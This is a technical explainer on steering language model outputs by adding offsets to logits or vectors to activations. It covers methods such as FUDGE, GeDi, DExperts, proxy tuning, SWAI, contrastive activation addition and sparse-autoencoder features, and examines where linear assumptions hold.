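# Steering language model outputs with added offsets: where the linear assumptions hold

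## How a model picks the next token, and where an offset can be added

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score for each possible next token. The scores become probabilities, and a short program picks one token. People who want a particular kind of output (politer, simpler, less toxic) can retrain the model or reword the prompt. They can also steer the model by adding a quantity, called an offset, to its scores or to the values inside it while it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the options: fine-tuning changes the weights (the numbers that training produced), prompting changes the input, and steering inside the model changes the values in between. Steering is easy to undo because the weights stay as they were.

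Adding an offset is one of the simplest changes you can make to a network. It works as intended only if the network responds in a fairly simple way too, and whether that is plausible depends on how the network computes its output.

### From prompt to scores

A tokenizer cuts a prompt such as "The film was" into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table called the embedding then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The openly available model gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and uses 2,880 numbers per vector (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The lookup ignores context. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example in which someone answers "How are you doing?" with "Not too bad actually". On its own, the lookup gives "bad"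 the same vector in that answer as in a complaint.

Context enters through the layers, of which gpt-oss-120b has 36. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, so each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector at a position, so that vector is a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have contributed so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. The vectors the model computes, including the residual stream, are its activations.

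This design makes it natural to add another vector from outside. According to Elhage and colleagues, information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do this by adding its negative. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) likewise describes a disturbance at one layer of the older GPT-2 design as travelling additively to the output. This holds for the disturbance itself, but every later layer also takes the altered stream as input and transforms it nonlinearly, so the layers' own contributions change in ways that are not simply additive. In gpt-oss-120b, for example, each feed-forward part holds 128 subnetworks ("experts"), and a router scores them from the stream and runs only the top four. A vector added earlier can change which four run.

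Normalisation is another nonlinear step. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that models need to rescale the stream because each layer adds to it, so it grows longer with depth. Before each attention and feed-forward part, gpt-oss-120b divides a copy of the stream by the root mean square of its entries and passes that copy on. An added vector of fixed length therefore has less effect where the stream is already long. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because it is linear apart from a variable scale factor. That factor is harder to ignore in steering, because the offset changes it.

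After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and applies the unembedding, a matrix of about 579 million numbers, with one row of 2,880 for every token in the vocabulary. The model computes each token's raw score, called its logit, by multiplying that token's row by the normalised vector, entry by entry, and summing the products.

### From scores to text

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i, then

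P(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary had only three tokens, "good", "bad" and "long", with logits 2, 1 and 0 after "The film was". Softmax gives them 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits matter: adding 5 to all three would change nothing.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. Temperature divides all logits by a number before softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 would raise "good" from 67% to 87%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95.

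*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding so that any difference between steered and unsteered text comes from the steering strength alone. But greedy decoding hides shifts that are too small to change the most likely token. For example, an offset of 0.9 on "bad" raises its probability from 24% to 44%, and the greedy output is still "good".

The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the procedure repeats for the next one. At each position, every attention part produces a key, which is used to compute how relevant that position is to later tokens, and a value, which is the information passed to them. The program stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes how the prompt first fills this store (the "KV cache"), and each new token then appends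 its own key and value at every layer. *CryptoGen* (2026), a work on encrypted text generation, explains that this reuse is possible because a new token needs only the earlier keys and values and none of the other earlier attention computations.

### Two places for an offset

The first place is the list of logits, just before softmax:

z′ = z + b.

Here b has one entry per vocabulary token, and most entries are usually zero. An and colleagues add the same constant to every token on a favoured list and nothing to the rest. In the three-token example, setting b = 1 on "bad" makes it as likely as "good", at 47% each. For any prompt, before any temperature or truncation, offsetting a single token changes its log-odds by exactly the offset. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability and the combined probability of all other tokens.

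The other place is the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes this formula as its basic setting, and most activation methods are variants of it. Nothing beyond the addition itself is exact, because the remaining layers stand between h′ and the logits. Experimenters put them there on purpose. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds its vector at layer 40, so that half the network still lies ahead to act on it.

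The stored keys and values make the two kinds of offset behave differently over a long text. A logit offset affects later computation only through the token it helped to choose. A vector added to the stream changes the keys and values that later layers compute at that position, and every subsequent token uses them, even if the steering has stopped by then. Usually the program reapplies the vector at every generation step, which *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a persistent bias on everything that follows. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that these repeated additions can compound across layers and steps and degrade the text, and proposes instead changing the stored keys and values once, after the prompt.

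The formula also assumes a single stream, which some large models no longer have. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open model of 1.6 trillion parameters that carries four parallel streams and remixes them between layers, so an experimenter has to decide which stream receives v. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with parallel streams, set streams 0 and 1 to zero together, and then restored one of them. Restoring stream 0 undid about 84% of the change in the output, while restoring stream 1 undid about 59%. The choice of stream probably matters for steering too, though their experiment removed information rather than adding it.

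"Target" has two senses here. The target side of a model is its output scores, where b is added. A target value is a number that an activation should reach. To reach it, the program measures how far h already extends along v and adds only what is missing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests this kind of intervention, called a set-point, alongside plain addition. A set-point doesn't assume that every input needs an equal push, but it still assumes that one direction is the right one.

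### Five linear assumptions

Someone who adds αv and expects more polite text is relying on several assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

1. One direction carries the property. Days of the week are a known exception in some models, where they lie on a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector means "one day later".
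2. The same direction serves every input. Braun illustrates success with word vectors: the difference between "man" and "woman" points roughly the same way as the difference between the German "Mann" and "Frau". Failure would be a politeness vector, built from English e-mails, that makes a French letter no politer or even ruder.
3. The effect grows in proportion to strength. Normalisation is one reason for doubt, because once αv is much longer than h, the rescaled vector hardly changes however large α becomes. The unit of measurement matters as well. In the three-token example, four successive steps of +1 on "bad" each add exactly 1 to its log-odds, but they raise its probability by 22, 24, 16 and 8 percentage points.
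4. Several offsets add up, so that a vector for cheerfulness and a vector for caution together give a text that is both. Braun points to earlier work in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In such a model the two vectors would partly cancel.
5. A shift in each next token carries over to the whole text. Suppose that an offset favours "wonderful" at every step. Each choice moves the intended way, and the result may be the word "wonderful" forty times in a row, which is not a favourable film review.

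Steering with logit offsets depends on much the same claims, but with a list of favoured tokens instead of a direction. One list may not suit every kind of text, because "sick" means illness in a medical note and can mean praise in a teenager's review. We know how an offset changes the probabilities for a single token, so the method depends mostly on the claim about whole texts.

### The linear representation hypothesis

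The usual justification for activation steering is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where researchers noticed that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" resembles the difference between those for "man" and "woman". If a model represents sentiment as a direction, adding an offset in that direction to its activations should change the sentiment of the output.

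*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that a substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong version says that all features are directions, and the fact that models represent the days of the week in a circle is evidence against it. The weak version says only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute this version, because a defender can always reply that a feature that failed was not among the "some".

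They recommend naming the model, the layer, the feature and the data each time. In one of their examples, researchers trained a small network on moves from the board game Othello and then fitted linear classifiers ("probes") to its activations. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but reached 99% at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's. The kind of network and the board were the same, so whether the feature appeared linear depended on how the experimenters had described it.

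Even where the hypothesis is true, it doesn't guarantee that one value of α will suit every input. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines a concept as linear if switching it on, with all else fixed, always moves the representation by some positive multiple of one vector. That multiple can vary between inputs, so the same α may be too weak for one input and too strong for another.

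A model may also store information without using it. A probe can show that a feature is represented linearly, but Lee and colleagues stress that this leaves open whether the rest of the model relies on the feature when producing output. Steering along a direction the model doesn't use would have no effect, or only unintended effects.

For offsets to add up, concepts must also be separable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains the effect of adding a direction by linearity, but says that avoiding side effects requires unrelated concepts to have directions at right angles under a suitable measure of angle. Real models seem not to meet this requirement, because they store more features than they have dimensions and the features overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) concludes that a vector computed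 from a limited set of examples can therefore pick up other features that happened to vary along with the intended one.

The hypothesis does not cover whole texts. The main theoretical results that Lee and colleagues review concern the next token and apply only to the last layer before the unembedding. Experimenters mostly find that steering works best in the middle layers, and their survey lists the reason for this mismatch as an open problem.

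Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering requires only some places in the model where an addition has predictable effects, not linearity everywhere. That seems right, and it means the effects have to be tested for each property, model and layer. The evidence comes from mathematical theory, tests in which the model answers with a single token, and measurements of activations. Other studies judge freely generated text, compare steering methods, or work on the largest models. These designs differ in what they can show. A single-token test, for example, can show whether an effect grows with steering strength, but not whether it lasts over a paragraph.

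## Adding offsets to the output scores

Methods that steer through the logits build the offset from a score s(v), which measures how well token v fits the property you want, and a steering strength λ:

z′(v) = z(v) + λ·s(v).

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) gives the resulting distribution, which follows directly from the definition of softmax:

P′(v) ∝ P(v) · exp(λ·s(v)).

Adding an offset s to a token's score multiplies its probability by a factor, and softmax rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The methods differ in whether s comes from a fixed list of words, a classifier applied to the unfinished text, or the difference between the outputs of two other language models. Researchers had tried all three by 2021, mostly on GPT-2, and much of the recent work applies the same formulas to newer models.

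### A fixed bonus for listed words

The simplest offset adds the same constant to the logit of every word on a chosen list. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) tested this as a baseline for its own method. GPT-2 Medium continued a neutral opening ("The issue focused on") for 80 tokens, using a list of words on a topic such as space or politics. Because a model could look on-topic by repeating the listed words, Yang and Klein counted related words from a separate list that the method had not used.

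With the bonus, texts contained fewer of these related words, averaging 0.14 against 0.22 for the unsteered model. The steered model often repeated the listed words many times, although Yang and Klein had tuned the size of the bonus. Human raters gave its fluency 2.5 out of 5, against 4.1 for the unsteered model. Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts a text, and the steered model's was slightly better than the unsteered model's (33.8 against 37.1), presumably because repetition is easy to predict. Perplexity is the usual automatic measure of fluency in this literature, but it can miss a failure this obvious.

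A single constant offset is hard to choose because the same value can suit one context and be too strong in another. An offset of 6.9 multiplies a token's odds by about 1,000. This raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 50%, which may be appropriate where the token would be a slightly surprising but good choice. Where the token already had a probability of 10%, the same offset raises it to 99%. The offset also stays the same after the token has appeared five times.

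You can also learn the constants. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses a single learned vector with one entry per vocabulary token. The vector stays fixed during generation, but the effect of each entry still depends on context, because the change in a token's log-probability is its own offset minus a term that depends on how probable the other offset tokens were. The paper's analysis therefore has to average the change over the places where the token occurs.

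Other methods learn a different offset for each position. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) describes one called BOLT, which optimises the offsets for both the wanted property and fluency. In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) have the model write a complete draft, then use the gradient of a scoring function, such as a sentiment classifier, to sample a better token for each position. The model then writes the text again, with a penalty on each token that grows with its distance in embedding space from the token sampled for that position. After several rounds, they keep the best version. This makes the offsets depend on the whole text, but requires generating the text several times.

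### Classifiers of unfinished text

FUDGE itself takes the offset from Bayes' rule. If a is the property you want, then

P(v | text so far, a) ∝ P(v | text so far) · P(a | text so far, v).

The model already computes P(v | text so far). A classifier can estimate the other factor, and its logarithm is the logit offset. Yang and Klein trained their classifier on the beginnings of texts, each labelled with a property of the finished text, so it estimates the probability that the property will hold at the end. In one output on the space topic, the model wrote about "a mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list, but it led easily to "Earth", which was. This version produced 0.59 related words per text, and raters found it about as fluent as the unsteered model.

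With a perfect classifier, the procedure would sample exactly from the base model's distribution over texts that have the property. Most other token scores don't guarantee this, because adjusting every token is not the same as adjusting the probability of whole texts (the later section on steering one token at a time covers the theory).

Bayes' rule also says when offsets add up: the properties have to be independent given the text. Yang and Klein tested this on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets. They gave GPT-2 the first line and added the log-probabilities from separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of a sentence. The second line met all three requirements 44% of the time, against never for the unsteered model. (Shakespeare managed 45%, because the automatic checker didn't accept archaic pronunciations or loose rhymes.)

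An ordinary classifier is slow here because it has to process every candidate token separately. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a small language model trained on text with its label placed in front. It runs this model once with the desired label and once with the opposite label, which gives the probability of every possible next token under both labels. For each token, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text with that token added has the desired label. *GeDi* raises this probability to a power ω greater than 1 and multiplies it by the base model's probability for the token. Guided generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance.

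Comparing two labels also cancels biases that appear under both. For example, a model trained only on film reviews assigns too much probability to words like "cinematic" under either label, so the excess cancels. Unlike a fixed bonus, these offsets also have a ceiling, because the logarithm of a probability is at most 0. Once the classifier is nearly certain of the label whichever token comes next, all tokens get almost the same offset, and the steering fades out because only differences between logits matter.

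### The difference between two models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classifier and subtracted one language model's logits from another's. They fine-tuned an "expert" on text with the desired property and an "anti-expert" on text with the opposite property, and steered a base model with

z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the expert and the anti-expert. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, spell out what this does to the probabilities. For any model, a token's logit is its log-probability plus a constant C that is the same for all tokens at that position. Substituting this for all three models and collecting the constants gives

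z′(v) = log P(v) + α[log P⁺(v) − log P⁻(v)] + C′.

Softmax exponentiates this and divides by the total, which removes C′:

P′(v) ∝ P(v) · P⁺(v)^α · P⁻(v)^(−α) = P(v) · [P⁺(v) / P⁻(v)]^α.

The steered distribution is therefore a product of three distributions raised to the powers 1, α and −α, called a product of experts.

In the earlier example, "good", "bad" and "long" have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% after "The film was". Suppose that an expert trained on hostile reviews gives them 20%, 60% and 20%, and an anti-expert trained on friendly reviews gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. The ratios of the expert's probabilities to the anti-expert's are 1/3, 3 and 1. The steered probabilities are 21%, 70% and 9% at α = 1, and 3%, 93% and 4% at α = 2.

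For a fixed text so far, the logits are exactly linear in α, and so are the log-odds between any two tokens. Each unit of α here adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of "bad" against "good". Offsets from several pairs of models would add up in the same exact sense. As with a plain offset, the probabilities are not linear (here "bad" gains 46 percentage points, then 23). Nor can you read a token's fate from its own offset, since "long" has an offset of zero and still drops from 9% to 4%. All of this holds for a single step. As soon as the steering leads to a different token, all three models continue from a different text, and nothing in the algebra says how their logits will change. (A vector added just before the unembedding also amounts to a logit offset, although *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out that such vectors can reach only a restricted family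 of distributions.)

The ratio can be very large for tokens that are improbable under both auxiliary models. If a nonsensical token has probability 0.01% under the expert and 0.0001% under the anti-expert, the ratio is 100. Liu and colleagues therefore first discard the tokens that are improbable under the base model, and add the offsets only to the rest. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) uses the same safeguard. It considers only tokens that are plausible under a large model, and scores each by its log-probability under that model minus its log-probability under a small one.

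Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts. The chance of at least one toxic text among 25 continuations fell from 52% to 13%, and perplexity rose from 25 to 32. With GeDi, the chance was 22% and perplexity was 60. Replacing the expert with the base model gave 19% and a perplexity of 52, so subtracting toxic text works better with ordinary text from the same source for comparison.

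In the sentiment test, the effect of a fixed offset strength (α = 3.2) depended on the prompt. The share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94% on neutral prompts, but reached only 36% on prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively.

### Transferring training from small models to large ones

Training may change a large model's logits in much the same way as it changes a small model's. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They subtracted the logits of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model from those of its chat version, then added the difference to the logits of the 70-billion-parameter base model. This closed 88% of the gap to the 70-billion chat model on average, over five tests of instruction following, arithmetic, toxicity and truthfulness. The steered model almost matched the chat model at following open-ended instructions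 (an 88.0% win rate against 90.4%), but on arithmetic problems it scored 32.0%, compared with 9.6% for the base model and 51.8% for the chat model.

The offsets seem to have affected style and reasoning more than facts. Within equations, they raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of the equals sign, where the model has to set up the calculation, and 0.056 to the right, where there is only one correct answer. On questions about common misconceptions, the words whose probability rose most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While". As α increased, the share of true answers kept rising up to α = 2, while the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4, possibly because the model then declined to answer more often.

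Researchers have since used the formula for several other purposes. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) reports a 21.5% relative improvement on six benchmarks when a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model guides the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) computes the offsets over bytes instead of tokens, so the models don't need to share a vocabulary. It improves Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from a different family.

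Another use is unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain documents. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, proved a condition under which the formula achieves this. Let P be the model that has seen the documents and Q the one you would get by retraining without them. If, for every token, the difference between the two small helper models' log-probabilities is m times the difference between those of P and Q, then α = 1/m recovers Q exactly. They concede that strict proportionality is probably too much to expect, but steering Llama 2 13B with two 7-billion-parameter helpers came close to retraining. The steered model scored 36.4 on questions about the news articles to forget and 43.9 on questions about those to keep, compared with 38.1 and 46.2 for a retrained model.

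In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) also tried banning the k tokens on which the models diverge most, which doesn't need proportionality. Both the ban and the linear offset worked over a wide range of settings, and the linear offset did best at α of about 1.5. On one of their two benchmarks, the ban did better against memorised text, while the linear offset was marginally better on questions. The linear offset therefore seems to be a good approximation, but not the only one that works.

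The offset can also push the model too far. Merchant and Levy give the example of a model that should forget the 2008 financial crisis. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, an oversteered model would give a lower figure, which is a new error rather than ignorance of the crisis. In their 2025 work, they also found that formatting could spoil the comparison between the small models. If the large model starts a list with "1." and the small models predict that different symbols will follow, the difference between the small models at that point is mostly noise.

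### SWAI: counting words instead of training models

All of these offsets require trained helpers. An and colleagues' method, SWAI, uses a fixed list again, but the list is based on word counts and applies only in certain places.

They start with texts that people have already labelled, such as news articles rewritten for elementary, intermediate and advanced learners of English. For each token and each level, they compare how common the token is at that level with how common it is at the others:

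s(v) = log[a / (A − a)] − log[b / (B − b)].

Here a is the token's count at the target level and A is the total count of all tokens at that level, while b and B are the corresponding counts for the other levels combined. To avoid extreme values for rare tokens, they first add 1% of the token's overall count to both a and b. They then divide s(v) by its approximate standard error, √(1/a + 1/b).

That division has a large effect. Suppose the target level has 100,000 tokens and the other levels together have 200,000. A word that occurs 200 times at the target level and 100 times elsewhere has a log-odds score of about 1.4, and a word that occurs twice at the target level and once elsewhere has the same score. After the division, the common word has a score of about 11 and the rare one about 1.1.

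At each step of generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable tokens, picks the 50 with the highest scores in the table, and adds 1.5 to their logits. The scores only determine which tokens get the bonus, so the strongest marker of the style gets the same increase as the token ranked 50th.

Because the favoured tokens all get the same offset, the exact rule for a single token also holds for the group. Its log-odds against all other tokens rise by 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. If the favoured tokens had a combined probability of 50%, they now have 82%. If another token had nearly all the probability and they had only 1%, they now have about 4%. A mild offset therefore has a large effect when the favoured tokens were already about as likely as the alternatives, and usually little effect where grammar or meaning allows only one continuation.

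An and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on rewriting news articles at a given reading level and on rewriting online requests to be polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o assigned each text to one of the three classes.

| Method | Reading level: accuracy | Reading level: perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Politeness: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 |
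| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 |

SWAI's lead on reading level is huge, but the baselines were weak. Prompting for elementary English is at a disadvantage because these are base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and its 37% accuracy is little better than the 33% expected from guessing. DExperts seems to have failed to work on reading level, rather than just done worse than SWAI. Its chance-corrected agreement was exactly zero, as it would be if the judge had put all its texts in the same class. On politeness, where DExperts did work, SWAI was 8 points more accurate, but its texts had clearly higher perplexity. An and colleagues didn't compare SWAI with activation steering, so their results don't show whether it is better to add an offset to the output scores or to the activations.

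The judge is a smaller concern. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated 85.2% of the same reading-level texts as correct. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate ones and 73% of advanced ones. But the human sample was small (probably 17 texts per level, judging by the percentages) and did not cover politeness.

On reading level, accuracy was 64.7% at a bonus of 1.0, peaked at 84.5% at 1.5, and fell at 2.0 and 2.5. The effect on the text is evidently not linear, even though each token's logits are exactly linear in the bonus throughout. The headline figure is the best result from this sweep, so it may be slightly too high.

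The strongest evidence that the word counts matter comes from two tests that used the wrong scores. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points on reading level and by 25 to 36 on politeness. When they steered towards elementary English with the table for another level, accuracy for elementary English fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Accuracy would not have fallen like this if the method worked only by giving a bonus to arbitrary plausible tokens.

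### Why a list suits style better than meaning

In the tables, the top entries for elementary English are "people", the full stop and "very". Those for advanced English include "being", "as", "by" and the comma. These entries suggest that such a list can control small choices that come up constantly, whatever the subject. Promoting full stops, for example, shortens sentences almost by definition. A list that ignores context can still be right most of the time, because how plain a word is changes little from one sentence to another.

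Toxicity was the one task where SWAI had no clear lead. The highest scores in the toxic table mostly belong to "you", insults and sexual words, but "black" and "woman" also rank above "dumb" because they are more frequent in toxic comments. The scores reflect only these word counts, while whether a sentence containing the words is toxic depends on the rest of the sentence. When An and colleagues steered towards toxic text, the judge recognised only 38% of the intended cases, against 58% for DExperts, whose offsets depend on context. Overall accuracy was similar (78% and 77%).

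Text in the right style can also fail to make sense. In one of the paper's examples of elementary English, about saving the Amazon, the model writes that rainforests don't exist only in Africa, then continues, "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa." The sentence is still elementary English, so a reading-level judge has no reason to reject it.

One possible fix is to let the table depend on the last few words. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) adds the log-probabilities of short word sequences from a style corpus, and finds that strengths above 1 can destabilise the text without improving the style. Merchant and Levy replaced their small neural models with tables of three-word sequences. These did surprisingly well on some questions, largely those that resembled the training text, but failed almost entirely on a benchmark with more complex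 questions. A few words of context were not enough to make a model forget a fact that people can ask about in many different words.

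## Adding vectors to the activations

A vector added inside the model can have effects that depend on context, unlike a fixed list of favoured tokens. The later layers combine the vector with what the model has computed from the text, so a single vector for weddings can make "bride" more likely in one sentence and "cake" in another. But nobody can predict the effect by inspecting the vector, so experimenters choose the vector, where to add it and how much to add largely by trial and error.

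### Vectors from contrasting examples

The quickest way to get a vector is to compare two prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced this method, called activation addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). You choose a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one to the same number of tokens as the longer. You run the model on each, record the residual stream entering a chosen layer, and subtract the second record from the first. You then multiply the difference by a strength and add it to the residual stream of a new prompt at a chosen position. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

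Subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, but one pair of prompts differs in more than the intended property. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of the same two-option question, followed once by the letter of the desired answer and once by the other letter. One question, for example, is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. With a(q, c) for the activation at the answer letter c after question q, the vector is

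v = (1/N) Σ [a(q, desired) − a(q, opposite)],

where the sum runs over N questions. This is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The subject of the question cancels within each pair. The difference between the letters "A" and "B" doesn't, and it cancels in the average only if the desired answer is "A" about as often as "B". When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, they could always separate them by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

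You can also train a classifier and use its weights as the direction. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted LLaMA 7B to answer more truthfully. They worked on its attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention part. They ran the model on 5,918 question-answer pairs with true or false labels and trained a linear probe on the output of every head. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best was 83.3% accurate. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes:

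x′ = x + ασθ.

Here x is the head's output, θ is the direction and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ, so α is measured in standard deviations. A second probe, trained to be at right angles to the first, still beat chance, which suggests that truthfulness takes up more than one direction even within one head.

A probe's weights can differ in direction from the mean difference. Suppose a property adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation, while unrelated noise adds the same random amount to both coordinates. The mean difference is (1, 0). The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). Steering with these weights would also change the second coordinate, which the property doesn't affect. The two directions can be close in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without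 Sacrificing Coherence* uses logistic regression on honest and dishonest answers, and the resulting direction is close to the mean difference at every layer.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) takes the difference in activations for each pair of examples, then uses principal component analysis to find the line along which these differences vary most. This analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, which would remove what the differences have in common, so for behaviours such as honesty the method first flips the sign of every other difference. The analysis doesn't determine which end of the line corresponds to "honest", so you still have to work that out.

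The direction in which activations vary most, their first principal component, may not match the property you want. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play up to 275 characters and compared the activations with those of the models' usual assistant persona. At the middle layer, the first principal component had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the difference between the assistant's average and the characters' average. They recommend using the mean difference for other models, because the first component isn't guaranteed to correspond to the assistant in them.

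All these vectors are the same for every input. *Representation Engineering* also tests a contrast vector, which is the difference between the activations from two runs of the current input under opposing instructions. This method was much stronger, but it takes extra computation for every input. If you steer several layers, you also have to recompute the vector layer by layer, since each change affects later layers.

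### Vectors for tasks, features and single sentences

A vector can also stand for a task. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with a new word, a model can complete it with that word's opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They averaged each head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a task, replaced the output of one head at a time with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten most influential heads.

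They added it at layer 9 of 28, at the last token of prompts that contained no examples. Accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, on questions that the model could answer when it saw ten examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream gave only 9.5%, so selecting the heads made a large difference. (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the procedure from examples to written instructions.)

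Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers, and they take this as evidence that the vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the layers that follow. Antonyms fit this explanation, since no single shift turns "hot" into "cold" and also "early" into "late", so the vector can't contain the answer. Adding a vector can therefore work even where the model's response isn't linear.

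A sparse autoencoder supplies vectors without contrasting examples. It is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the two steps for an activation x:

z = φ(xW_enc + b_enc),
x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

The encoder computes the feature values z with a simple nonlinear function φ. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's row of W_dec and sums the results to give x̂, the approximation of x. Researchers guess what a feature means from the texts that activate it, and steer by adding its decoder row to the stream. They usually don't steer with the encoder's weights, because those are for detecting the feature, like the weights of a probe.

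A feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily help produce it. In an example from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a feature in Gemma 2 was strongly active on tokens such as "primary", but steering hard with it made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from "primary". The paper therefore scores features by their effect on the output, and finds that those with high scores steer better.

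Finally, you can search for a vector by gradient descent. Turner and colleagues describe how Subramani and others (2022) kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a vector until the model reproduced a particular sentence almost perfectly. This shows how much one vector can control. But each sentence needed its own search, and the procedure does nothing to make a vector useful for other sentences.

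### Layer, position and strength

Experimenters usually try adding the vector at many different layers. CAA had its largest effect at layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In GPT-2 XL, the wedding vector worked even at the first layer, and its effect peaked at layer 6 and then declined. A vector added early is processed by more layers, but the earliest layers may not yet represent an abstract property such as refusal in a usable form.

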